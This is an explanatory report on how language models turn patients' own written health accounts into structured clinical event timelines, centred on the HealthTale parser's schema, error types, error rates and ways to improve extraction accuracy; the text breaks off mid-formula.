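# Making language models reliable and transparent when they turn patients' own accounts into clinical events

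## From a patient's account to a list of events

Clinical event extraction converts free text about a person's health into a structured list. Each entry records one symptom, medication, test or other occurrence, with its dates and details in fixed fields. For decades, people built extraction tools mostly for clinicians' notes. Large language models now make it practical to work from patient narratives, which are accounts of their health that patients write or dictate in their own words. The parser is the software that does the conversion, an event is one entry in its output, and the schema is the fixed list of fields and permitted values that every event must follow.

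A clinician can scan a list of events much faster than the patient's account it came from. But the list also makes mistakes hard to see, because a wrong date in a table looks just like a right one.

Related software has already reached patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an agent in the Google Health app that gathers a patient's context before an appointment, helps them rank their questions and writes a summary. The study enrolled 802 people in the United States. In surveys afterwards, those who had used the agent reported feeling better prepared than the control group. The researchers did not study what happens in the visit itself, leaving that to later work.

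### Why the account matters at a first appointment

A clinician meeting a patient for the first time has little to go on besides the patient's account. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, collected the classic figures on how much diagnosis depends on the history, meaning what the patient reports when a doctor asks. Hampton and colleagues attributed 82.5% of diagnoses to the history in a 1975 study of 80 British patients. Sandler found it decisive in 56% of 630 patients in 1979, and Peterson and colleagues credited it with the final diagnosis in 76% of patients at an American outpatient unit in 1992. These studies predate much of modern imaging and their figures vary widely, but even the lowest is more than half. More recently, in *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, ChatGPT reached the right diagnosis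 in 23 of 30 published cases from the history alone, and in 28 once it also had the examination and laboratory findings. All of this evidence concerns histories that a doctor drew out or wrote up, which are easier to work from than a patient's unaided prose.

Clinics are short of the time it takes to get a patient's history. *Review of interruptions in a pediatric subspecialty outpatient clinic* covers 81 visits, in which physicians spent 15.8 minutes on history with new patients and 9.7 with returning ones. Patients also don't always get to tell their history. For *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (2019), Naykky Singh Ospina and colleagues analysed 112 recorded encounters. According to a summary in CMAJ, doctors asked about the reason for the visit only a third of the time, and interrupted the answer after a median of 11 seconds. Specialists asked less often than primary care doctors (20%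 against 49%), and when a patient with a long history meets a new doctor, that doctor is often a specialist.

Clinics try to fill this gap with intake forms. In *Concordance between patient‐reported and physician‐documented comorbidities and symptoms*, Umashankar, Basu and colleagues (2023) studied one such form at a breast cancer centre in San Francisco, comparing the answers of 168 new patients with metastatic disease to physicians' notes from the same first visit. They measured agreement using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 42 symptoms, only cough and shortness of breath reached moderate agreement (0.40 or more), and patients reported nearly every symptom more often than physicians recorded it. Agreement was much higher for conditions that a test can confirm, such as diabetes (0.83), than for anxiety (0.30). Most clinicians at the centre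 did not use the form's summary.

The gap also appears outside cancer care. *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test* found that patients in English general practice reported a median of five symptoms, while their doctors recorded one. *Making Symptoms Visible* reports that when children with cancer rated their pain at home as bad or extreme, the medical record mentioned pain only 22% of the time, though the clinical team never saw the ratings as they came in.

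Patients' own accounts can also be wrong. Umashankar and colleagues excluded 37 of 222 patients (17%) because they had wrongly reported having metastatic cancer. A parser that copied those reports faithfully would have recorded a serious falsehood. Still, nine patient-reported symptoms were associated with shorter survival, compared with one physician-documented symptom. Dozens of separate tests will produce a few such associations by chance, but a gap of nine to one suggests that the physicians' notes missed real information.

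A tick-box form also loses the patient's story, even when it records the symptom. Smith, Chin and Munzner (2026) argue in *HealthTale* that intake forms favour standardised answers and leave little room for context, and that electronic records hold coded diagnoses, treatments and tests without the circumstances patients use to make sense of their illness. Patients' spoken accounts supply some of this context, but out of order and with gaps.

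### How patients write

*Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, a systematic review, describes consultation notes as terse and telegraphic, with hardly any grammatical subjects and few finite verbs. A note can omit the subject because every line is about the patient unless it comes under a heading such as "family history". Patients, however, write in sentences, and they write about their mothers, their children and friends who had the same condition as well as about themselves, so a reader has to keep track of who had which illness.

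A hospital discharge summary has an admission date and a discharge date, from which a reader can work out many of the other dates. Patients also differ from records in how they date events: they use their age or other events ("after the move"), or give no date at all. In posts from an online forum on chronic illness, Smith and colleagues found writers who mixed several of these methods within one story. They also found that patients routinely include job changes, moves and other life events that a record would leave out. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *PVminerLLM* that a single message from a patient to a clinic can likewise contain a medical doubt, distress, a money problem and a preference about treatment, even though the messages in their collection average only 40.5 words.

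Earlier tools often misread patients' everyday vocabulary. In *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, Park, Hartzler and colleagues (2015) ran MetaMap, a widely used program that matches phrases to a medical dictionary, on 9,657 posts from a cancer community. MetaMap split "chemo brain", the patients' name for the mental fog after chemotherapy, into a treatment and a body part. It mapped "I'd" to "incision and drainage" and "hi" to Hawaii or to a gene. The researchers' automatic checks flagged almost half of its 383,572 matches as problematic.

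Language models read words in context and avoid most blunders of this sort. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) mention a model that turned "pins and needles in my arms" into the clinical term paraesthesia. But context can also cause problems. One synthetic patient in their benchmark interrupts a description of a skin complaint to recall a childhood sunburn at the beach, and a parser has to decide whether the sunburn is relevant medical history. Some words are ambiguous however good the model is. *Probing Patient Messages Enhanced by Natural Language Processing* describes two patients who both write "headache", one with a cluster headache and the other with signs of temporal arteritis, which differ greatly in urgency.

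*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) measures how a patient's voice affects a model's diagnoses. A model retold 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one full of money and work worries and the other full of family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models then answered the exam questions. They gave 26% more wrong answers to the patients' versions than to the clinician's, although an audit had found the original facts in all of them. One case of frontotemporal dementia matters more here than that figure, because most models took a denial for a symptom. In the clinical version, the man denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the metaphorical version, he says he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations.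 The patients' versions were synthetic and longer than the clinical one, and the models were small by current standards, so the 26% may not hold for the strongest systems.

### The parsing step in HealthTale

HealthTale, which Smith and colleagues built at the University of British Columbia with the digital health company Thrive Health, covers the whole process from a patient's written account to a visual timeline. It is meant to help patients prepare for a first appointment and bring a one-page timeline, on paper or on a screen.

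The patient first enters a name and date of birth, so that the software can turn ages into calendar years, and then types their story as free text. The program sends that text to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt that restricts the answer to HealthTale's event schema. The model returns a list of events, each with an identifier and these fields:

| Field | Permitted values | What it holds |
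|---|---|---|
| Title | Free text | A short name for the event, such as a drug |
| Notes | Free text | Further detail |
| Designation | Symptom, Medication, Treatment, Provider, Test, Procedure, Diagnosis, Life Event | The type of event |
| SpecificConcern | Free text, Other, or Life Concern | The problem the event belongs to; always Life Concern for a Life Event |
| BroadConcern | Free text, optional | A wider group, such as mental health |
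| StartDate | Unspecified, Early, a date, Current | When the event began |
| EndDate | Unspecified, Early, a date, Current | When it ended |

The four kinds of date value are an important part of the design. *Unspecified* means the patient gave no indication of when the event happened. *Early* means the patient gave no date, but the rest of the story shows that the event came before the first dated one. An explicit *date* can be a calendar date or an age, which the software converts. *Current* means the patient gave no date but implied that the event is ongoing.

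A layout program then sorts the events into horizontal tracks by concern and places them from left to right in columns for events with no time given, the past, dated periods and the present. Where the story has a gap of more than roughly two and a half years, the program usually starts a new period with its own scale, so that a year with many events gets more room than a decade with none. The patient can add or edit events before the visit, though few patients changed much in testing.

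Smith and colleagues report that the parser misparsed 41 of 1,090 events, so their statement that the model only transforms the text and adds no new information describes their intention. A schema can keep "Illness" out of the Designation field, but the model can still choose "Diagnosis" for a sentence where it is wrong.

Any schema also limits which facts can be kept. Singh and colleagues tried a different fixed schema, which kept about 75% of the facts in a narrative on average; only 1.9% of the extractions lost nothing. Some of that loss was deliberate, because their prompt told the model to leave out home remedies, among other things. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, argue more generally that a narrow schema leaves out events that may define a particular patient's case, while an exhaustive one soon becomes unworkable. HealthTale works around this with a free-text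 Notes field, which can hold nearly anything, but only if the model puts it there.

*CliniCIRCA*, which builds timelines from discharge summaries, also uses different categories for time. Its tags are exact (the text contains a written date), approximate (a reader can work the date out from the admission, the discharge or the date of birth), pre-admission and indeterminate. HealthTale has no equivalent of "approximate" and turns both "12 March 2019" and "maybe 2019" into dates.

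### One account, worked by hand

Take an invented patient with a birth date in March 1988, who types this in October 2026:

> I was diagnosed with lupus in my late twenties. My mum had a clot once. Started prednisone after the divorce, maybe 2019, came off it last spring. The joint pain never really went away. They never found anything on the scan.

A careful reader using HealthTale's schema might produce six events. BroadConcern is optional and stays empty.

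| Title | Notes | Designation | SpecificConcern | StartDate | EndDate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus diagnosed | Late twenties | Diagnosis | Lupus | 2016 | 2016 |
| Mother's blood clot | Mother, not patient | Life Event | Life Concern | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Divorce | Before prednisone | Life Event | Life Concern | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Prednisone | Start year uncertain | Medication | Lupus | 2019 | Spring 2026 |
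| Joint pain | "Never really went away" | Symptom | Lupus | Unspecified | Current |
| Scan | Nothing found; body part not given | Test | Other | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Almost every cell required a judgment. "Late twenties" covers March 2015 to February 2018, and 2016 is only the middle of that range. "Last spring" probably means the spring of 2026, but in October some people would use it to mean the spring of 2025. "Maybe 2019" could date the prednisone or the divorce. The table assigns it to the prednisone, which leaves the divorce undated, although the patient made clear that the divorce came first. No row uses Early, because nothing in the account places the clot or the divorce before the lupus diagnosis, which is the first dated event.

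The mother's clot fits the schema worst of all, because there is no field for whose illness an event is and none of the eight types covers family history. If a parser left the clot out, the clinician would lose a fact that may matter, but if it filed the clot as a Diagnosis, the patient would appear to have had it herself. The table lists it as a Life Event, which is a stretch, so the title and the note have to make clear that the clot was the mother's.

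The patient leaves some links unstated. She does not say that the prednisone was for lupus, or that lupus causes the joint pain. Most clinicians would assume both, and the table includes both; a stricter annotator would enter Other. Even a guess is risky for the scan, which might have been of her joints, her chest or her head. A scan that found nothing is still an event, and "nothing found" has to go in the notes because the schema has no field for results. Her hedges go there too. "Never really went away" suggests a pain that eased but persisted, and Current alone would not show that it eased.

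### Scoring a parser

To measure a parser, researchers compare its output with a reference annotation, the answer that human experts have agreed on. Suppose the table above is the reference annotation and a parser returns five events. Four match the table: the lupus diagnosis, the prednisone, the joint pain and the scan. The fifth is a blood clot, listed as the patient's own diagnosis. The parser leaves out the divorce.

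Precision is the share of the parser's events that are right, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Recall is the share of the reference events that the parser found, here 4 of 6, or 67%. F1 combines them in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

The clot counts against the parser twice, as a wrong event and as a missing one, and the divorce counts once. F1 does not otherwise account for the consequences of an error. A parser that got the clot right but dropped the scan and the divorce would score only a little higher, at 0.80, although it would have given the clinician no false information.

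F1 is calculated the same way for any task of finding things. Park and colleagues' automatic checks for MetaMap's failures had a precision of 83.00% and a recall of 92.57%, for an F1 of 87.52%. The score also depends on what has to match. Fodeh and colleagues' best results were 83.82% for the broad category of a passage, 80.74% for the finer category and 87.03% for locating the words. In the lupus example, a scorer who required the exact year might mark a parser wrong for dating the diagnosis to 2017, even though the patient's words allow that year.

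### Four views on the main safeguard

There are four main views on how to make such a parser fit for clinical use. The first is that the extraction itself must become more accurate, so that few errors are left to catch. The second is that every event should link to the patient's own words, so that a reader can check it immediately. The third is that the parser's uncertainty should be visible and doubtful events should go to a person for review. The fourth is that the patient should make the decisive check, because she knows what she meant and can correct the list or answer a question about it. A clinic could adopt all four, but their supporters disagree about which one to rely on most when the others fail.

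## How often parsers go wrong, and in what ways

The kinds of errors parsers make partly determine which safeguard matters most. A clinician who doubts a date can ask the patient about it, but she has no reason to ask about an event the parser left off the list.

### The kinds of error

A parser could misread the invented lupus patient's account in at least twelve ways:

| Kind of error | What the parser returns | What the patient wrote |
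|---|---|---|
| Omission | No event for the divorce | "after the divorce" |
| Fabrication | Prednisone, "10 mg daily" | No dose anywhere |
| Split event | "Started prednisone" and "Stopped prednisone" as separate events | One course of the drug |
| Merged events | "Lupus with joint pain", 2016 to Current | A diagnosis, and a symptom with no start date |
| Wrong type | The scan as a Procedure | A test |
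| Wrong health concern | The scan under "Blood clot" | No reason for the scan |
| Wrong date | Prednisone ends in 2019 | "came off it last spring" |
| Lost date | Lupus diagnosis, Unspecified | "in my late twenties" |
| False precision | Prednisone starts on 1 January 2019 | "maybe 2019" |
| Lost negation | "Scan: abnormality found" | "They never found anything" |
| Lost hedge | "Constant joint pain" | "never really went away" |
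| Wrong person | Blood clot as the patient's own Diagnosis | "My mum had a clot once" |

Every output in the middle column fits HealthTale's schema, so a program that checked only the format would accept all twelve. The kinds of error also overlap. A parser that lists the mother's clot as the patient's diagnosis gets both the person and the event type wrong, and a merged event often hides an omission. Two annotators can therefore agree that an output is wrong but count it differently.

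Researchers have documented many of these errors in real systems. *Text Mining Analysis of Symptom Patterns in Medical Chatbot Conversations* (2025) describes a model that sometimes missed casual phrases such as "My head is heavy". It also warns that a fever followed by a sore throat could be counted as two events when the patient had one illness. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), which covers patients' social circumstances and habits, reports the opposite error. Its model tended to return only one event of each type per record, so a patient who changed jobs twice might appear with a single job.

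*Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (2025) used an older, smaller kind of language model to look for symptoms of long COVID. The model had difficulty with negation when a list of symptoms followed "negative for", and it often marked a symptom as present when the note mentioned only a "history of" it. The main failure Zhang and colleagues found in their timelines was false precision, in which the model turned hedged statements into firm ones.

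### HealthTale's evaluation and error counts

Smith and colleagues evaluated HealthTale in four stages, looking at parsing among other things. They first gave the parser 42 existing stories, word for word, and revised its prompts based on the results. Twenty of the stories were posts from a Reddit forum on chronic illness, and people with complex conditions had written the other 22 in earlier study sessions.

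Next, 34 patients typed their own stories in half-hour sessions and talked through the resulting timelines. The first 19 sessions, held in three rounds, led to changes in the visual design, the editing screen and the instructions to patients. The last 15 were the final evaluation. Three clinicians from the industry partner's network then reviewed finished timelines in hour-long interviews.

The researchers counted misparsed events in three sets of stories. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate in each set, which is the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the count.

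| Source of the stories | Misparsed events | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 17 of 320 | 5.3% | 3.3% to 8.3% |
| Elicited stories | 6 of 345 | 1.7% | 0.8% to 3.7% |
| Patient testing | 18 of 425 | 4.2% | 2.7% to 6.6% |
| All | 41 of 1,090 | 3.8% | 2.8% to 5.1% |

The 4.2% error rate from patient testing is the best guide to how the parser would do on a new patient's story. The other 665 events came from stories the researchers had used to refine the prompts, and software usually does better on the text its developers tuned it on. Even so, the Reddit posts had the highest error rate of the three sources, about three times that of the elicited stories. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance. One possible reason is that the Reddit writers were addressing fellow patients, while the study participants knew they were writing a health history.

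### From single events to whole stories

A patient brings a whole timeline to the appointment, so it also matters how many timelines contain an error. If every event has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that a story with *n* events contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The Reddit posts yielded an average of 16 events each, and the elicited stories 15.7. The average for patient testing is unclear because Smith and colleagues do not state how many sessions produced the 425 events. It would be 12.5 events per story if they came from all 34 sessions, which is fairly close to the other two sets, or 28.3 if they came from only the final 15. The project's published list of wrongly categorised events covers only those final sessions, which hints that the 425 events came from them alone.

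| Source of the stories | Stories | Events per story | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 20 | 16.0 | 58% |
| Elicited stories | 22 | 15.7 | 24% |
| Patient testing, if all sessions | 34 | 12.5 | 42% |
| Patient testing, if final sessions only | 15 | 28.3 | 71% |

These percentages are probably too high, because errors are unlikely to be independent. One misread date can misplace several events that the patient dated from it, and a confusing story will produce more errors than a clear one. The same number of errors therefore falls in fewer stories. This clustering also means the confidence intervals above should be somewhat wider.

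The average number of errors does not depend on whether errors are independent. At the overall rate of 3.8%, ten new patients with 16 events each would have about six misparsed events in total. Real stories may be longer, since several participants said they would write in more detail before an actual appointment. A 30-event story would have a 68% chance of containing an error, again if errors are independent. For a 16-event story to have only a 5% chance, a parser would need an error rate of about one event in 310, roughly a twelfth of HealthTale's rate.

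### What the count leaves out

The 1,090 events are the ones the parser returned, so they don't include any it missed. In the terms of the previous section, HealthTale's precision was about 96% and its recall is unknown. If the parser found nine in ten of the events in those stories, it missed about 117, almost three times the number of errors that Smith and colleagues counted.

*HealthTale* also does not define a misparsed event, identify who judged the events, or mention a second judge. In the one example it describes, the parser put some events in the column for the undated past although the patient had given enough information to place them on the timeline. It is unclear whether an invented dose in the Notes field or a dropped "maybe" would have counted as a misparse. The project has published the Reddit and elicited stories with the parsed events, so other researchers could count the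 omissions and fabrications in those 42 stories.

### Other tests on patients' own words

HealthTale used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since surpassed it and would probably make fewer errors on the same stories. Two other studies from 2026 also used patients' writing, but for different tasks, so we cannot use their results to estimate how much the error rate would fall.

The closer of the two is *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026). They had nine models extract drugs, conditions and side effects from patients' posts on Reddit and the health site WebMD, and compared the results with physicians' annotations. The table gives the best score any model achieved on each item, where 1 is perfect.

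| Item | Best score |
|---|---|
| Main condition | 0.97 |
| Name of the drug | 0.97 |
| Name of the side effect | 0.91 |
| Dose | 0.75 |
| Frequency of the side effect | 0.75 |
| Duration of the illness | 0.56 |
| Duration of the side effect | 0.48 |

The weakest models did far worse on the lower rows, scoring 0.22 for the duration of the illness and 0.19 for the duration of the side effect. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, were an older generation than HealthTale's. Still, the pattern matters for anyone who builds timelines, because the models could nearly always name what happened to a patient but often failed to establish how long it lasted.

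HealthTale's much lower error rate may be due partly to its schema as well as its newer model. A parser that can answer Unspecified or Current needs to work out durations less often, and a lenient judge may accept any date consistent with the story.

The other study, *AskGLP1* (2026), covers patients' experiences with GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. Its software first picks out the Reddit posts that describe someone's experience with a medication. In a test on 200 posts, it kept 47, of which 41 were correct, a precision of 0.87. Human annotators, who hadn't seen the software's output, identified 59 posts that qualified, so the software missed 18, a recall of 0.69. Most of its errors were omissions, which HealthTale's count leaves out.

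### Errors in clinicians' notes

Clinicians and patients write so differently that error rates on clinicians' notes do not apply to patients' accounts. Studies of notes are still useful because several sort errors by type.

One such scheme comes from Nghiem, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text*. They annotated 1,449 items of patient history in 61 outpatient notes and compared each model's output with the annotations in five categories:

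- **Exact match:** the model marks exactly the right words and gives them the right type.
- **Relaxed match:** the type is right, and the words overlap with the annotated ones.
- **Mismatch:** the words overlap, but the type is wrong.
- **Under-detection:** the model misses an annotated item.
- **Over-detection:** the model marks text that the annotators did not.

GPT-4o, given no examples, missed 48% of the annotated items. It also marked 1,498 passages that the annotators had not, more than the total number of annotated items. Smaller models trained on the task did better, but the best still made 61 errors for every 100 annotations. Some of the difficulty came from the categories, such as "modifying factor", which can be a drug, an action or something in the environment.

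Error rates were especially high for the timing and context of an illness. Nghiem and colleagues link this to the number of non-medical words in those items, and patients' accounts use mostly such words. Longer notes led to more errors but not a higher error rate, which gives some support to using one rate for stories of every length, as the calculation above does.

Family history was the easiest category, with an error rate as low as 18%. But in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, neither of the two models ever extracted a family history of cancer, although the reference data contained cases. The researchers suggest that the information may have been scattered across several notes. The difference matters for patients' accounts, which have no "family history" heading to guide a parser. In the lupus example, the mother's clot appears between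 the patient's own diagnosis and medication.

People also make mistakes at this work, but of a different kind. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where*, had three small models and a research assistant fill in a 185-field form from 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis. The assistant filled in 98.4% of fields correctly and the best model 86.0%, or about 3 wrong fields per report against 26. The assistant's errors were mostly data-entry slips, such as reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not entering them in three separate fields. The best model did well on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), but got only 77.3% right on fields with a fixed set of options, where it had to interpret negations and match different terms for the same finding.

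The strong result on dates is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found in patients' posts, probably because ultrasound reports usually give dates in full, whereas patients write phrases like "after the divorce". The form also had only two date fields.

Li and colleagues also found that errors clustered in a few reports, where unusual formatting or many negated and conditional findings brought the best model's accuracy below 65%. If errors cluster the same way in patients' accounts, a clinic would see many timelines with no errors and a few with several each.

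### Why the rates cannot be lined up

The error rates from HealthTale (3.8%), Li and colleagues (14%) and Nghiem and colleagues (61%) are not directly comparable, because each divides a different count of errors by a different total. HealthTale's rate is the share of returned events that are wrong. Nghiem and colleagues add up wrong, missed and superfluous items and divide by the number of annotations, so their rate can exceed 100%, as it did for GPT-4o (164%). By HealthTale's measure, GPT-4o's output would have an error rate of roughly 74%.

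Suppose a parser reads the lupus account and correctly returns the diagnosis, the prednisone, the joint pain and the scan, but leaves out the divorce and the mother's clot. Its error rate is 0% by HealthTale's measure, because everything it listed is right, but 33% by the measure of Nghiem and colleagues, because it missed two of the six events.

Scores also depend on how empty fields are counted. Li and colleagues counted a field as correct when both the model and the reference left it blank, which is reasonable for a form but raises the score when many fields are blank. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (Klusty, Solie and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from a test on the records of 100 patients. For the year a patient's type 2 diabetes began, the model had an accuracy of 85% but an F1 of zero, because F1 gives no credit for shared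 blanks. Neither the model nor the experts recorded a year for 85 of the patients, and their answers never matched for the other 15.

A parser can also look much more accurate when a study scores fields separately than when it scores whole events. A HealthTale event has seven fields, and an error in any of them makes the event wrong. If a parser got each field right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get only 87% of whole events right.

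### When the reference is wrong

All of these rates assume that the reference annotation is correct. Dates are the clearest case where it may be wrong. Klusty and colleagues found notes that placed an injury "about a decade ago" or in early childhood. The experts wrote down an approximate date, while the model left the field empty, which was scored as a miss. Leaving the field empty is arguably the more honest answer. For traumatic spinal cord injury, the model's F1 was 0.85 on whether the injury had happened and 0.67 on the year, and some of that gap comes from dates that nobody could have determined from the text.

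Experts also overlook things. When specialists reviewed the disagreements in the same study, they confirmed that the model had found some diagnoses and events that the human annotators had missed. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, a manual review of 100 records found 78 apparent errors, of which 55 were the model's and 23 were faults in the reference or the scoring. In one case, the model and the annotators had merely chosen different words as the sign of a patient's living situation.

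Routine hospital data can be as unreliable as the model being tested. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compares a model's output with data that staff had already entered for radiotherapy patients. The model's value differed from the staff's in 8.6% of test-set cases, but on review, about 7.5% of the staff's entries were wrong. A disagreement rate of that size is therefore a poor measure of how often the model was wrong.

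This problem grows as parsers improve. If a parser misreads 4% of events and the reference is wrong on 7%, most of the disagreements between them may come from errors in the reference, and a better parser would score hardly any higher. To measure progress at that level, researchers have to check every disagreement against the text, preferably using judges who do not know which answer came from the model.

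Annotators can agree on what a patient's account supports, but they cannot know what the patient meant. The lupus patient knows whether she took prednisone for her lupus, while the annotators have to guess. A reference annotation can therefore show that a parser was faithful to the account, but not that the parser's list of events is true.

### Whose accounts parsers misread

An average error rate may hide large differences between patients, for example by dialect, spelling, first language or literacy. The evidence is mostly indirect, because studies that vary how patients write tend to score diagnoses or recommendations rather than extracted events.

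The experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest. In one version, each model extracted a retold exam case into a fixed schema, then answered the question from the extracted fields without access to the story. On average, the models answered 56.4% of questions correctly when the story was in a clinician's voice and 51.5% when it was in a patient's. The questions and answer options were the same, so the difference of about five points must have come from the extraction.

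That does not prove that the patients' style was the cause, because their versions usually contained extra details, such as a home remedy, and about half did not give the age as a number. Singh and colleagues caution that the synthetic voices do not represent real communities, and the physicians who rated the voices found the one full of family and tradition the least realistic. When answering directly from the stories, larger models (up to 24 billion parameters) were more accurate overall but showed no sign of a smaller gap between the voices.

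Spelling may be a smaller problem than dialect, but a model could recognise every misspelled word and still rate a complaint's urgency differently. Mama and colleagues cite a medical language model that still recognised clinical terms after researchers replaced letters at random, but they warn that unusual slang and rare dialect phrases can mislead models. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which typos and colourful language changed the urgency that models assigned to patients' complaints.

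Mama and colleagues' "fuzzy speech" benchmark tests how well models diagnose disease from 3,600 sets of synthetic patient accounts, each written at three levels of noise. It doesn't measure extraction, since a model can miss a symptom and still name the right disease, or find every symptom and name the wrong one. But the researchers generated each account from a known set of symptoms, so others could reuse the data to measure how many of those symptoms a parser finds as the noise increases.

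Existing tests on real patients' writing also leave out some of the people a parser might misread most. Yu and colleagues kept only English posts of at least ten words, then discarded 59% of those for containing too little clinical information. The patients who tested HealthTale were aged 24 to 65, with a median age of 31, and the researchers recruited them through social media and word of mouth. Smith and colleagues do not break down the parser's errors by age, first language or education.

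## The case for making the extraction itself more accurate

The first view is that extraction itself should be more accurate because people have little time to check the results. A link to the patient's words helps only if a reader follows it, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it. An event extracted correctly needs no further work. Accurate extraction also helps patients who would struggle to proofread a timeline as much as those who would gladly do it.

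Testing of *HealthTale* gives some support for making extraction more accurate. A decade ago, tools that turned free text into timelines relied on users to correct mistakes. Smith and colleagues expected their patients to do more of this than they did, and errors often stayed in the timeline. They still take the low error rate as a sign that language processing "has passed a crucial usability threshold". If patients rarely correct the timeline, what the clinician reads depends largely on the parser's accuracy.

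However, a tool can be usable long before it is reliable enough for care. By the earlier calculation, a parser would need about a twelfth of HealthTale's error rate for 95% of 16-event stories to be free of errors. Developers have four main ways to lower the error rate: constrain the output, train the model on the task, have a second model check the first, or have several models vote.

### Constraining the output to a schema

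A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding limits that choice. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how a provider compiles the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next.

After a parser writes the field name "Designation", constrained decoding would rule out every token that cannot begin one of the eight permitted values, even if the model gave that token a high probability.

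Instructions alone work much less well than the structured output function that providers offer. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, had a model fill in a table from 30 outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis. With a plain prompt, it misnamed 113 columns and left out 18. When they told it more firmly to keep to the structure, it misnamed 147. With the structured output function, it misnamed and omitted none.

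Valid output can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions that each came with a source text and a schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in HealthTale, produced valid output 97.9% of the time, but only 77.9% of its values matched the reference exactly, and it got the whole answer right in 44.2% of cases. The best model on plain text matched 83.0% of values.

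The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". Partial credit for overlapping words raises Sonnet's score to 85.8%, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the shortfall. The texts were mainly Wikipedia passages, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the figures do not predict an error rate for patients' accounts. They do show how far validity and accuracy can diverge, which is why *LLMStructBench* (2026) scores the two separately.

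A schema can even cause errors. When *ExtractBench* repeated 210 extractions with the providers' structured output modes, accuracy sometimes fell. A model working from a prompt alone can skip a difficult field or leave it blank, but a grammar that requires a value removes that option. If HealthTale's schema had required a calendar date for every event, the parser would have had to invent one for the lupus patient's joint pain. The schema instead allows *Unspecified*. The problems in *ExtractBench* arose with complex schemas, so HealthTale's short, flat schema should cause fewer.

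### Training a model on the task

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. For PVminerLLM, Fodeh and colleagues collected 1,137 messages from a Connecticut health system, charitable clinics in Texas and patient surveys. Patients wrote 757 of them and clinicians the rest. Experts gave each relevant passage a broad category and, in most cases, a finer one, and marked the text that supported the labels. In one message, a patient asks whether to call another office or wait to hear from it. The experts labelled "Do I call them" as active participation and "or do they reach out" as exploring options. These categories describe communication and social circumstances more than clinical events, so the task is closely related to timeline parsing but not identical.

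During training, the model receives the instructions, a message and a note of whether a patient or a clinician wrote it. It then predicts the experts' answer token by token, and the training procedure adjusts it to make each correct token more probable. Only the answer counts towards this adjustment, so the model is not trained to reproduce the instructions. Training leaves the original model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged and adjusts only a small set of added ones.

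The table gives F1 scores for the largest model, Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Broad category | Finer category | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 57.7 | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| Detailed prompt | 62.3 | 43.7 | 55.0 |
| Detailed prompt with two examples | 64.9 | 51.2 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.8 | 80.7 | 87.0 |

The main weakness of prompting was that the model missed relevant passages. With the detailed prompt, 85% of the passages Llama marked were right, but it found only 41% of those the experts had marked. It also returned malformed or truncated answers and confused neighbouring categories. The prompt described the model as an expert with over 95% accuracy, but its performance fell short of that.

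Fine-tuning fixed most of the omissions, raising recall for passages to 86%. The gain was especially large for money problems. Llama found 23% of them with two examples in the prompt and 85% after fine-tuning. Model size also mattered much less after fine-tuning. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 2 on the finer categories with the detailed prompt and 72 after fine-tuning, far above the prompted Llama's score.

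Training's advantage over prompting would probably be smaller today, because current models follow long instructions much better than Llama 3.3. Some of the gain must also have come from learning the experts' conventions, such as where active participation ends and exploring options begins. HealthTale's categories, such as Medication and Test, require less of this learning because they mostly have their everyday meanings. Training also helps little with things that rarely occur in the examples, and three of the finer categories still had an F1 of zero afterwards.

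To reduce the remaining errors, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM2*, added a second round of training called preference optimisation. They took the experts' answer to a message, *y*⁺, and made three wrong versions of it. One had a label that the model often confused with the right one, one lacked an item, and one had an extra item. The model then learned to prefer the right answer to each wrong one, *y*⁻. The score of an answer is a weighted sum over its tokens:

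s(*y*) = Σ *w*ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ)

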